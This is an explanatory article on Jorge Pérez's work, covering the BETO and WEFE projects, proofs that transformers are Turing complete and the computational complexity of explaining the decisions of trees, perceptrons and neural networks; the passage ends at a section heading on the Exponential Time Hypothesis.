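# Jorge Pérez on what transformers can compute and how hard machine learning models are to explain

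## Who Jorge Pérez is, and the ideas the work rests on

Jorge Pérez is a Chilean computer scientist who trained as a database theorist. In artificial intelligence, he studies what a given neural network design can compute if its internal numbers are chosen well, and how much computation it takes to explain why a model made a particular decision. Most of this work is mathematical. On the first topic, Pérez and colleagues proved that an idealised transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models, in which each position in a sequence draws information from the others) can carry out any computation. On the second, they compared kinds of model by how hard it is to answer precise questions about their decisions, and designed a logical language for asking such questions.

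Pérez earned a computing degree in 2004 and a doctorate in 2011, both at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, according to the researcher register of ANID, the national research agency. Nearly all the publications listed there concern databases and the semantic web, a long-running effort to put data online in a form that programs can query. Many deal with SPARQL, the query language for such data. One, *Counting beyond a Yottabyte*, warns in its subtitle that one feature of a new version of SPARQL would keep people from adopting that version. Pérez's later work on AI takes the same approach of starting with a formal language and working out how much computation it takes to answer questions in it.

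Pérez taught at the University of Chile from 2011. According to *Jorge Pérez*, an undated biography from the Latin American AI gathering Khipu, Pérez was on the faculty for more than ten years and also held a research post at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD), leading technology transfer there. The biography also lists a 2009 Microsoft Research doctoral fellowship, the first for a Chilean, and a 2016 Ten-Year Award from SWSA, the semantic web researchers' association.

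Pérez no longer seems to hold the university post. ANID still lists it as current, but Khipu describes it in the past tense, and *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025), a software paper that Pérez co-wrote, gives the company Cero as Pérez's only affiliation. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, does not include Pérez in the lists of researchers in its *Memoria Año 2022* (2023) and *Memoria Año 2023* (2024), though it does include Pablo Barceló, a frequent co-author.

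Pérez is chief product officer of Cero, a company that contacts patients about their appointments. Y Combinator's *Cero* lists him, Mauricio Quezada and Felipe Rodríguez as founders and 2017 as the founding year. Quezada recalls in *Cero* that two doctoral students who did not want academic careers met with Pérez, then a professor, to look for something else to do. They decided to run surveys over WhatsApp. Their first trial was an automated survey asking students how the last class had gone, and more than 80% answered. Rodríguez, a dentist, saw that the same tool could help with patients who miss appointments. Pérez worked on it at weekends until the company could pay salaries, and Y Combinator, a start-up investor, took it on in 2021. When Quezada wrote, Cero was contacting more than 1.5 million patients a month in four countries to confirm appointments, send reminders and reschedule.

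### Writing for the public

Pérez has written little about AI for a general audience. Two pieces appeared in *Bits de Ciencia*, the magazine of the University of Chile's computer science department. The earlier one, *La revolución de las redes neuronales artificiales* (2019), marks Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun winning the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Pérez tells a story of stubbornness, in which Hinton kept working on neural networks after academics gave up on them in the early 1970s. Pérez writes that they gave up partly because of proofs about what a single artificial neuron cannot do, but mainly because the promised human-like systems never arrived.

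In the sceptical passage near the end, Pérez reports the laureates' view that neural networks lacked the ability to build models of the world, "something like common sense", and could not learn from images alone that a cat cannot fly. Pérez also reports their warning that the next step would come from radically different ideas. An unattributed sentence between these, that general intelligence requires understanding the world beyond the task at hand, reads like a gloss on the same view. The closing thought, that the field owes its revolution to three obstinate people and will have to wait for new ones to lead the next, is plainly Pérez's own.

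Some parts of the laureates' forecast have held up better than others. Language models in late 2026 easily answer questions about flying cats and do research-level mathematics, largely because researchers scaled up networks built on attention, a mechanism that Pérez had already credited to Bengio and colleagues in his article. LeCun's prediction that machines would have to learn without labelled examples has held up better, since these models learn first from raw text.

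The later piece is about whether a machine can see better than a human. It is part of Universidad de Chile's *Aplicaciones de la inteligencia artificial*, a set of short articles in an issue of Revista BITS de Ciencia whose masthead lists Pérez on the editorial committee. Javier Carrasco, Aidan Hogan and Pérez start from a familiar comparison on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An expert human failed to include the right label among five guesses 5.1% of the time, and a strong network failed only 2.3% of the time. But those photographs are all full quality, so the three degraded them by removing colour, lowering the resolution, cropping, or all three at once. They then looked for the "minimal positive image", the lowest-quality version that a classifier still gets right, and measured quality by the size of the compressed file.

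The experiment used 15 images from each of 20 simplified classes and four networks that had each held the ImageNet record. For the networks, a search started with the full picture and removed information. People started with nothing and added information until they could name the object, because they would have remembered the full picture. People coped better with lost colour and resolution, while networks could manage with a smaller patch of the image. This fits earlier evidence that such networks rely on texture, which is visible even in a small crop. The researchers then showed people the networks' minimal images and showed the networks the people's. People recognised between 74% and 93% of the networks' images, depending on the network and the type of damage, while the networks recognised between 3% and 42% of the people's.

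That gap is large, but the two procedures differ. People who wait until they feel sure will stop at a more detailed image than they need, which understates human ability, but the researchers also discarded images that people guessed wrongly, which overstates it. Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez point out that all four networks predate 2020 and were trained only on undamaged pictures. They conclude only that a score on clean images may not carry over to a face that is half hidden or far away.

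A general web search turned up no interview with Pérez on AI risk, regulation or policy, and it would be guesswork to assign him a position. (Marcelo Arenas, a co-author since the database years, did sit on the expert committee for Chile's national AI policy, according to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción, Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*.)

### A language model, a bias test and a constitution

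Alongside the theory, Pérez helped to build things that other people could use. The best known is BETO, a Spanish version of Google's language model BERT. BERT learns by filling in words that its trainers have hidden from a text, after which anyone can adapt it to a specific task with a modest number of labelled examples. Google had released models for English and Chinese, plus one that covered more than 100 languages at once. Cañete, Chaperon and colleagues (2023), in *Spanish Pre-trained BERT Model and Evaluation Data*, trained a model of the same basic size, with 110 million parameters, on about three billion words of Spanish from Wikipedia, subtitles, news, United Nations documents and similar sources. (The paper reached the web in 2023, but the model itself goes back to about the end of 2019.)

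BETO beat the multilingual BERT on most tasks. It scored 82.0% against 78.5% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The results on question answering were mixed, and Cañete and colleagues found that nearly half the examples in one machine-translated training set marked the answer in the wrong place. They also acknowledge that a multilingual model five times the size, with training data in several languages, did better still, scoring 85.6% on the sentence task. The results therefore supported a Spanish-only model only over a multilingual model of equal size. BETO mattered partly because Spanish had no other model like it. *Lessons learned from the evaluation of Spanish Language Models* (2022) describes it as the only Spanish model for a surprisingly long time, before many others appeared.

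WEFE, the Word Embeddings Fairness Evaluation framework, deals with an older way of representing language. A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors also pick up stereotypes from the text. Researchers had proposed several scores for this, but the scores took different inputs and came out on different scales, so nobody could easily tell whether they agreed. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020), in *WEFE*, put them all in one form. A query consists of target words, which stand for social groups ("she", "woman"; "he", "man"), and attribute words ("physics", "poetry"). One of the scores, WEAT, takes each target word w and computes

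d(w) = (average similarity of w to the first attribute set) − (average similarity of w to the second),

then adds up d over the first group and subtracts the total for the second. Zero means no measured bias. WEFE uses each score only to rank embeddings from least to most biased, and rankings are easy to compare even where the raw numbers are not.

Across seven public embeddings and 25 queries, the scores tended to agree about gender but agreed much less about ethnicity and religion. Researchers had earlier adjusted a Google News embedding to remove gender bias. On WEAT, the adjustment cut the gender figure from 0.90 to 0.16 but the ethnicity figure only from 0.53 to 0.52, so an embedding that passes one fairness test can be about as biased as before on another. WEFE has since become a software library with five methods for reducing bias and more than 42,000 downloads, as Badilla and colleagues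 reported in 2025. It still works only on fixed word vectors, though an extension to the context-dependent vectors that transformers produce was planned.

The third project came out of Chilean politics. In 2016 the government invited citizens to meet in groups of 10 to 30 and discuss what should replace the constitution written under Pinochet. It expected at most 3,000 meetings, but more than 8,000 took place. The 106,412 participants had to choose the constitutional concepts they thought most important and write a short argument for each. Fierro, Pérez and colleagues (2017) released 205,357 of these arguments, with labels, in *200K+ Crowdsourced Political Arguments for a New Chilean Constitution*. More than 120 paid annotators had classified the arguments as policies ("the state should…"), facts or values. Two thirds were policies. The tagging contributed to the official report on the process.

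It had also taken months, so the team tried to automate parts of it. Their best classifier put the right concept among its top five guesses about 90% of the time. That test was lenient, because the program chose only among the government's concepts for one topic. The topic of duties had just 12 concepts, so five random guesses would succeed 42% of the time. Sorting arguments into policy, fact and value went less well, with a score of about 65% on a measure that gives the three classes equal weight. *Citizens at the forefront of the constitutional debate* (2020) later used the arguments to study who took part and what they raised. The constitutional effort restarted after the protests of 2019. Over 78% of voters asked for a new text in 2020, and almost 62% rejected the draft in 2022, according to *Stance Inference in Twitter through Graph Convolutional Collaborative Filtering Networks* (2023).

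### Networks, running time and proof

All of these projects report the results of running particular programs on particular data. The theoretical work is different, and it needs a few definitions.

An artificial neuron multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and applies a simple function F to the sum, giving the output F(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). A layer is a row of neurons that take the same inputs, and a network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. Training means adjusting the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. In the magazine article, Pérez uses "perceptron" for any single neuron. In the research on explanations, the word means more narrowly a classifier that outputs yes when the weighted sum reaches some threshold t, and no otherwise. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, has several layers, typically with F(z) = max(0,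 z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Several layers of neurons can compute functions that a single neuron cannot, and a small example shows how to prove this. The function "exclusive or" outputs yes if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a perceptron could compute it. It must output no when both inputs are 0, so t is greater than 0. It must output yes when only the first input is 1, so w₁ ≥ t, and yes when only the second is 1, so w₂ ≥ t. Then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t, which is more than t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1. Therefore no such perceptron exists. An MLP can compute the function as F(x₁ + x₂) − 2F(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four possible inputs.

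Someone could instead train a thousand perceptrons on exclusive or and see them all fail. That would be decent evidence, but it wouldn't rule out that the next one might succeed. The proof does, because it covers every choice of weights. The second half of the example shows a limit of this approach. The formula proves that good weights for an MLP exist, but not that training would find them.

The other half of Pérez's programme concerns running time. Suppose a model takes n yes-or-no features and someone wants to know whether any input makes it output yes. For a perceptron, it is enough to switch on every feature with a positive weight, switch off the rest, and compare the sum with the threshold, so the work grows in proportion to n. A procedure runs in polynomial time when some fixed power of the input's size (n, n², n³) bounds the number of steps, and computer scientists treat this as the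 formal meaning of "efficient". Trying every input is not efficient in this sense, because there are 2ⁿ of them. With 100 features, a machine that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Nobody knows a method that answers this question efficiently for every MLP. Small groups of neurons can act as the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so anyone can turn a logical formula into an MLP that outputs yes exactly when the formula is true. An efficient way to tell whether an MLP ever outputs yes would therefore also tell us whether a formula can ever be true. That problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, including many scheduling, routing and packing puzzles. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but whether it does is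 the P versus NP question, which is still open.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a whole class of models. If a question about MLPs is NP-hard, no procedure can answer it quickly for every MLP unless P equals NP. A particular trained network may still be easy to analyse.

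## The proof that transformers can compute anything computable

Computer scientists define "any computation" using a simple device, the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol, a head that rests on one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a fixed table gives a new state, a symbol to write, and a move of one cell to the right (+1) or left (−1). The machine accepts its input if it reaches an accepting state. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that Turing machines cannot carry out. A type of device is Turing complete if it can do everything that Turing machines can.

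In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent neural networks are Turing complete. These networks read an input one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers after each symbol. A fixed number of neurons is enough, because a single number with enough digits can hold a text of any length. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló sketch how this works in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). They write a string of bits as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0, so that 100110 becomes 0.311331. If x is this fraction, and σ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, then σ(4x − 2) is the first bit of the string. Adding or removing a bit at the front is just as easy. Two such numbers can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of its head.

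The 2019 paper proves that transformers are Turing complete, even though they don't update a running memory as they read. It proves the same for the Neural GPU, a network that repeatedly updates a grid of numbers. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gives the full proof for transformers.

### Attention ignores order

In attention, each position j in a sequence has two vectors, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The network scores a third vector, the query, against every key and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values, w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. In practice, transformers compute the weights with softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, so every position gets some weight. Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among positions tied for the highest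 score.

The proof uses the original 2017 transformer design, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input at once. The decoder then produces output vectors one by one, and can attend to both the encoder's results and its own earlier outputs.

Suppose that nothing in the input marks position. Every a then enters the network as the same vector, with the same score and the same value, so the average depends only on what share of the string is a and what share is b. The strings aabb and aaabbb are both half a and half b. Each layer therefore computes the same vectors for both, and the transformer gives the same output. But aabb has an even number of a's and aaabbb has an odd number, so no transformer without position information can check whether the number of a's is even. A machine with two states and no tape to write on can do that. (Oddly, such a transformer can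 check whether a string has more a's than b's, which takes more than a fixed amount of memory if you read the string symbol by symbol. It only has to average +1 for every a and −1 for every b.)

The standard fix is a position encoding, a vector that depends on the position and is added to the symbol's vector. In the proof, the encoding of position n contains a constant, n, 1/n and 1/n².

### The simulation

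The theorem is that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that accepts exactly the same strings. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough. The vectors need 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries for a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, which is 33 entries for five states and three symbols, however long the input is. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine from a description on its tape, so a single transformer can run any program given in its input.

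The transformer has no tape, but the decoder's outputs form a log of the computation. The output for step i contains the machine's state, the symbol under the head and the direction of the previous move. To write the next entry, the decoder has to work out the next state and symbol.

The first decoder layer applies the machine's table. Each state or symbol is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which one it is. A small feed-forward network (an MLP) combines the state and the symbol into one such list for the pair. Multiplying that list by a matrix with one row per pair gives the new state, the symbol to write and the move.

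The next symbol is harder to determine because it depends on where the head has gone. The head starts at cell 0, so its position is the sum of its moves so far. Attention cannot add these moves, so the second layer averages them instead. It sets every query and key to zero, which makes all the scores tie, and hard attention then weights every move equally. After i + 1 moves, the average is c(i+1)/(i+1), where c(i+1) is the cell the head has reached.

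The third layer finds the last step at which the head was on that cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. The score in this construction is minus the size of the dot product of query and key, so attention picks the key whose dot product with the query is closest to zero. For each earlier step j, the dot product is

1/((i+1)(j+1)) × [c(i+1) − c(j) + 1/(3(i+1)(j+1))].

If the head was on a different cell at step j, the product is at least 2/(3(i+1)²) in absolute value. If it was on the same cell, c(i+1) − c(j) is zero and the product is at most half that bound. Among visits to the same cell, the product shrinks as j grows, so attention selects the latest visit.

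For example, take an input of two symbols, in cells 1 and 2, and a head that moves +1, +1, +1, −1. The average move is 2/4, so at step 4 the head is at cell 2. The third layer then compares the earlier steps:

| Step j | Cell at that step | Move | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.521 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −0.061 |

Step 2 comes closest to zero. Whatever the machine wrote at step 2 is the symbol under the head at step 4.

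Two cases need separate treatment. While the machine is reading its input for the first time, the decoder copies each symbol from the encoder. When the head reaches a new cell beyond the input, there is no earlier visit to find, so attention lands on the previous step. Because the head moves at every step, it cannot have been on the same cell one step earlier, so a final feed-forward network can treat this result as a signal to fill in the blank symbol.

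### What the proof assumes

Hard attention lets the third layer copy a single log entry, whereas softmax would blend in a little of every other entry. Pérez and colleagues say their proof does not work without hard attention. The proof also needs residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and so carry the new state past the attention blocks. It requires one output for every step of the machine, with no limit on the number of steps. It also requires unlimited precision, because after a million steps the third layer may have to separate dot products that differ by less than a trillionth.

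Pérez and colleagues also prove that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many position codes. A symbol together with its code is therefore a symbol from a larger finite alphabet, and the argument about proportions applies again. If there are 1,000 codes, for example, any string of more than 1,000 symbols has two positions with the same code. If one holds an a, the other a b, and all the rest c, swapping the a and the b leaves the proportions of symbol-code pairs unchanged, so the transformer gives the same output whichever comes first.

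But no particular computation needs unlimited precision. By a corollary in the 2021 paper, a transformer can simulate a machine that takes at most T(n) steps on inputs of length n using about log T(n) bits per number and T(n) outputs. For a billion steps, that means roughly 30 bits per number, which is ordinary for a computer, but up to a billion output vectors.

The proof sets the weights by hand from the Turing machine's table, so the theorem, like the formula for exclusive or, doesn't show what training will find. Training can fall far short of what the theorem proves possible. In *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020), Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal trained a transformer to copy sentences of 5 to 12 words, a trivial task for a Turing machine. With ordinary position encodings, it learned that the 13th token always ends the sentence,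 and it never produced a longer copy.

Turing completeness also limits what we can determine about transformers. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever accept a given input, so no program can decide this for every such transformer either. Pérez and colleagues planned to study which practical questions about language models become unanswerable for this reason.

### Residual connections and chain of thought

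The 2019 paper left open whether residual connections are essential. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that only one of them is, the connection around the block where the decoder attends to the encoder. Without it, the block outputs only an average of the encoder's values. Under hard attention, that average depends only on which of the n positions tie for the highest score, so it can take at most 2ⁿ − 1 values no matter how long the computation runs. The researchers then trained small transformers to take a number and output the next five. The full model scored 100. Without the essential connection it scored 0, answering 42 with "27 27 27 27 27", and without a connection that is dispensable in theory it scored 99.8. On German–English translation, where a model can do much of the task by copying and matching words, removing the essential connection cut the score only from 32.9 to 24.1.

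They also proved that a transformer doesn't need position encodings if each position can attend only to earlier ones. The proportions of a's and b's up to each point then determine the order.

The need for many outputs turned out to matter most. Language models commonly write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much these steps add for decoder-only transformers, which have no separate encoder and underlie most language models. Without intermediate steps, these transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly what a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do. If some standard but unproved conjectures hold, they therefore cannot check whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. They gain little if the number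 of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, they can imitate any machine with a finite memory. With polynomially many steps, they can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

The proof resembles the 2021 proof. The tokens record changes to the tape, and attention averages the head's moves to locate it. This proof drops the special position encodings but still assumes hard attention, precision that grows logarithmically with the number of steps, and a slightly modified version of a standard rescaling step.

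In hindsight, the outputs in the 2021 proof are also a chain of thought. Each contains a state, a symbol and a move from a finite list, just as a token comes from a finite vocabulary. The theorem therefore describes what a transformer can do by running repeatedly on its own output. A single pass is far weaker, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

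### Softmax

Whether softmax transformers are Turing complete remained an open problem until late 2025, when *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that they are. Picking out one log entry is hard with softmax, but counting is easy because it only takes an even average. The proof therefore simulates counter machines, which are also Turing complete. They have no tape, only a few counters that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. For general inputs, the transformer also needs relative position encodings, which depend on the distance between two tokens. Without them, this construction cannot even recognise palindromes.

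This result also implies that an idealised learner, given all inputs up to some sufficient length, will find a transformer that is right at every length. This goes beyond the 2021 theorem, but the learner searches for the simplest transformer that fits, and ordinary training comes with no such guarantee.

The construction is also extremely slow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of machine steps. Their own softmax transformers avoid this and tolerate heavy rounding, but need more layers and longer vectors for longer computations.

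Brösamle and Eckstein also tested which theory better predicts practice by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote out the whole search failed beyond a certain length. The older theory suggests that more precision should help, but going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, while enlarging the model did help. Models of the same size that replaced their working with a summary from time to time reliably solved very hard puzzles. The experiment covers only one task, and Brösamle and Eckstein stress that even their more realistic theory overestimates what transformers learn.

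### Constant precision

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that any Turing machine can be simulated by a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits per parameter. They use hard attention and simulate a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue, removing an item from the front and adding a new one at the back at each step. The transformer's context window, the recent tokens it can attend to, serves as the queue. The window only has to be as long as the tape that the Turing machine uses, even if the computation takes far more steps.

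The table below compares the resources needed to simulate t machine steps on s cells of tape, leaving out constant factors. The figures for Jiang and colleagues come from Brösamle and Eckstein.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | What else changes with length | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | log t | Nothing | t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | log t | Nothing | t |
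| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | t | Nothing | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log log t | Layers and vector length, as log t | t |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Constant | Position encoding | t × s |

A follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), cut the number of outputs per machine step from about s to sᶜ, where c can be as small as one likes if the transformer has enough layers and attention heads.

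Constant precision is compatible with the 2021 result that fixed precision breaks completeness, because the two results assume different position encodings. In the 2021 setting, each position in the input has a permanent code, and fixed precision allows only finitely many codes, so some positions become indistinguishable. Li and Wang's codes instead depend on how far a token is from the newest one, and there are only three, for the newest token, the oldest in the window and everything in between. As the window moves, each token in turn becomes the oldest and the transformer reads it then, so it never has to pick out an arbitrary earlier position.

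The encoding must specify how far back the oldest token is, and that distance grows with the input. Li and Wang acknowledge that longer inputs require a new encoding, which a formula supplies, while all the other parameters stay the same. Writing the distance takes about log s bits, so the position encoding now contains the growing number that was previously in the network's internal calculations. Any other proof of completeness at constant precision must also change some part of the 2021 setting. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), for instance, keeps the precision constant but lets the vectors grow longer with the input.

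The negative result seems to hold even for more realistic transformers if nothing may change with input length. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study softmax transformers with rotary encodings, a common type of encoding that represents positions as angles. They prove that no single transformer of this kind with finite precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, because the rounded angles start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. They group the 2021 theorem with results that need a new network for each input length. That is a little unfair, since the theorem's transformer uses the same weights for all lengths and only its precision grows.

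These softmax transformers remain limited even with unlimited precision. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so when one digit decides the answer, the right token's score cannot stay ahead of the others by a fixed margin on long inputs. The bound doesn't apply to hard attention, which can put all its weight on one position, or to the construction by Jiang and colleagues, which multiplies the attention scores by log n and allows neurons that jump straight from 0 to 1. Qiao and colleagues also prove that finite-precision transformers become Turing complete if they run in a loop with an external memory and simple tools, as AI agents do.

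## How hard it is to explain a model's decision

Many people who work with machine learning believe that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. This belief is hard to test because nobody has settled what "interpret" means. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), including Pérez, defined interpretability in a way that let them prove theorems about it. They chose a few precise questions about a model's decision, called explainability queries, and worked out how much computation each query takes for each kind of model. Trees count as strictly more interpretable than networks on a query if, for example, the query is solvable in polynomial time for trees but NP-hard for networks.

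The paper's example is a journal whose editors let a machine accept or reject submissions. An editor could tell a rejected author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got the submission accepted. The editor could also say that the machine rejects every paper of more than 10 pages in a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains, or that it accepts only 1 in 20 papers that don't cite the journal. These explanations correspond to three of the queries: the smallest change, a sufficient reason and a count.

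### Four queries on one example

The models in the paper take yes-or-no features, written 1 or 0, and give a yes-or-no answer. For example, a perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6 outputs yes on the input (1,1,1,0), because the weighted sum is 10.

The smallest-change query is to find the fewest features someone would have to flip to reverse the answer. Here one flip is enough, because switching off the first feature lowers the sum to 5. For any perceptron, a computer can rank the features by how much flipping each one would lower the sum. In this case the amounts are 5, 3, 2 and −1, where the last is negative because switching on the fourth feature would raise the sum. Flipping the top k features, leaving out any that would raise the sum, lowers it as much as possible with at most k flips. If that doesn't reverse the answer, no other set of at most k flips will.

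A sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values that fixes the model's answer whatever the other features are. The first two features form one, because they contribute 8 even if everything else is off. The first and third also form one, with 7. The smallest sufficient reasons have two features, because no single feature is enough. Even the first contributes only 5. We can use the same ranking to find a sufficient reason by keeping the top k features and checking whether they guarantee the answer.

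Another query is whether a proposed reason is sufficient. For a perceptron, it is enough to set every remaining feature to its least favourable value and see whether the decision changes. The second and third features together fail this check because the sum drops to 5 when the other two are off.

The counting query takes a partly specified input and counts how many ways of filling in the rest, called completions, the model accepts. With only the first feature fixed at 1, there are eight completions. The perceptron rejects (1,0,0,0), whose weighted sum is 5, and accepts the other seven. So the first feature alone almost settles the answer, but it isn't a sufficient reason, because that would require the perceptron to accept all eight.

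### Why neither trees nor linear models always win

Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons and MLPs with decision diagrams. A decision diagram tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a yes or a no. Branches may merge, but no path tests the same feature twice. A decision tree is a diagram whose branches never merge.

The results classify problems by difficulty. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer has an easily checked proof, such as a completion that disproves a proposed reason. A #P-complete problem involves counting solutions, which most researchers think is harder than finding one. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

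| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a given reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting accepted completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

MLPs are the hardest or joint hardest in every row because they can imitate logical formulas. For any network of points and links, we can build an MLP with one feature per point that outputs yes when every link has at least one end switched on. It outputs no when everything is off, and the smallest change that produces a yes is to switch on the smallest set of points that touches every link. Finding that set is a well-known NP-complete problem called vertex cover.

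Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for decision trees than for perceptrons. Every path in a tree that leads to the opposite answer differs from the input on some features, and a sufficient reason has to include at least one of them to block that path. If three such paths differ on features {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, fixing features 2 and 3 blocks them all. When there are thousands of overlapping lists like these, nobody knows a fast way to find the smallest set that blocks every path. Perceptrons avoid this problem because their features can be put in a single ranking by weight.

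Counting accepted completions is easier for a decision tree than for a perceptron. In a tree, a computer can work upwards from the leaves. At each test of a free feature, half of the completions go each way, so the share accepted is the average of the shares for the two branches. This shortcut doesn't work for a perceptron. In the example, switching on all the free features brings the sum to 11, which is 5 above the threshold, so the accepted completions are those that switch off features with a total weight of at most 5. Counting them amounts to counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-complete.

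But exact counting is hard for perceptrons only when the weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a table of running totals gives the exact count in polynomial time. Even with large weights, an efficient method can get within any chosen percentage of the right count. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for MLPs, so counting is as hard for perceptrons as for MLPs only when the count must be exact and the weights are very precise.

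Most of these gaps between models depend only on the assumption that P differs from NP. The gap between trees and MLPs on the smallest sufficient reason depends on the stronger assumption that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends on the choice of queries, and a small change to a query can matter a lot. The NP-complete entry for trees looks worse than it is, because it concerns finding the smallest sufficient reason. For many purposes, a sufficient reason with no superfluous features is good enough, and a computer can find one for a tree in polynomial time. It starts with the features tested along the input's path, which always form a sufficient reason, and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a feature out only if the remaining set is still sufficient. With an MLP, checking whether a set is sufficient is already coNP-complete.

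An explanation can also be easy to compute but hard to understand. If a perceptron has 10,000 features, all of weight 1, and a threshold of 5,000, and every feature of the input is on, a computer can immediately find a smallest sufficient reason. But that reason has 5,000 features, and nobody would learn much from reading it. The paper presents its results as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and folk wisdom about a subjective one, and doesn't claim to define interpretability. Read that way, the results hold up well, because MLPs never turn out to be easier to explain than the simpler models.

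The authors also list the focus on worst cases as a limitation and suggest looking for properties of a model that better predict how hard it is to explain in practice. The number of layers is an obvious candidate.

### Deep and shallow networks

The complexity classes in the table do not distinguish deep networks from shallow ones, because every query is already hard for MLPs with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore turned to parameterized complexity, which studies how hard a problem is when one number in it, k, is small and the rest of the input is large.

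Vertex cover shows why this helps. Finding k points that touch every link in a network of size n takes about 2ᵏ × n steps, or about a million when k = 10 and n = 1,000. Researchers call problems like this fixed-parameter tractable, because a larger k never raises the power of n. The clique problem is to find k points that are all linked to one another. Trying every set of 10 points out of 1,000 takes about 10²³ tries. Faster methods exist, but in all of them the power of n still grows with k.

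Above the tractable problems, there is a hierarchy of classes that researchers believe get harder at each level. Level t is defined using logical circuits in which every path passes through at most t gates with many inputs. The problem is to decide whether such a circuit can output yes with exactly k of its inputs on. The 2020 paper uses a version of the hierarchy built from majority gates, which output yes when more than half of their inputs are on. These gates resemble neurons, which also add up their inputs.

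For the smallest-change query, k is the number of flips. In a restricted MLP, the number of digits in each weight grows at most with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Barceló and colleagues prove that for restricted MLPs with 3t + 3 layers, the query is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The query is therefore no harder than level 10 for networks with 6 layers (t = 1) and at least as hard as level 11 for networks with 36 layers (t = 11). If level 11 is harder than level 10, then 6-layer networks are strictly easier to explain than 36-layer ones. In general, the result separates networks with 3t + 3 layers from those with 9t + 27 in the same way.

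The figures 6 and 36 reflect the gap between the two bounds. The theorem doesn't establish whether a seventh layer makes a network harder to explain, and it covers only the smallest-change query. That query isn't easy for 6-layer networks either, since it is at least as hard as the lowest level of the majority ladder. Fellows, Flum and colleagues (2008) proved in *W-Hierarchies Defined by Symmetric Gates* that this level is the same as the lowest level of the standard ladder, where the clique problem is among the hardest.

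### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

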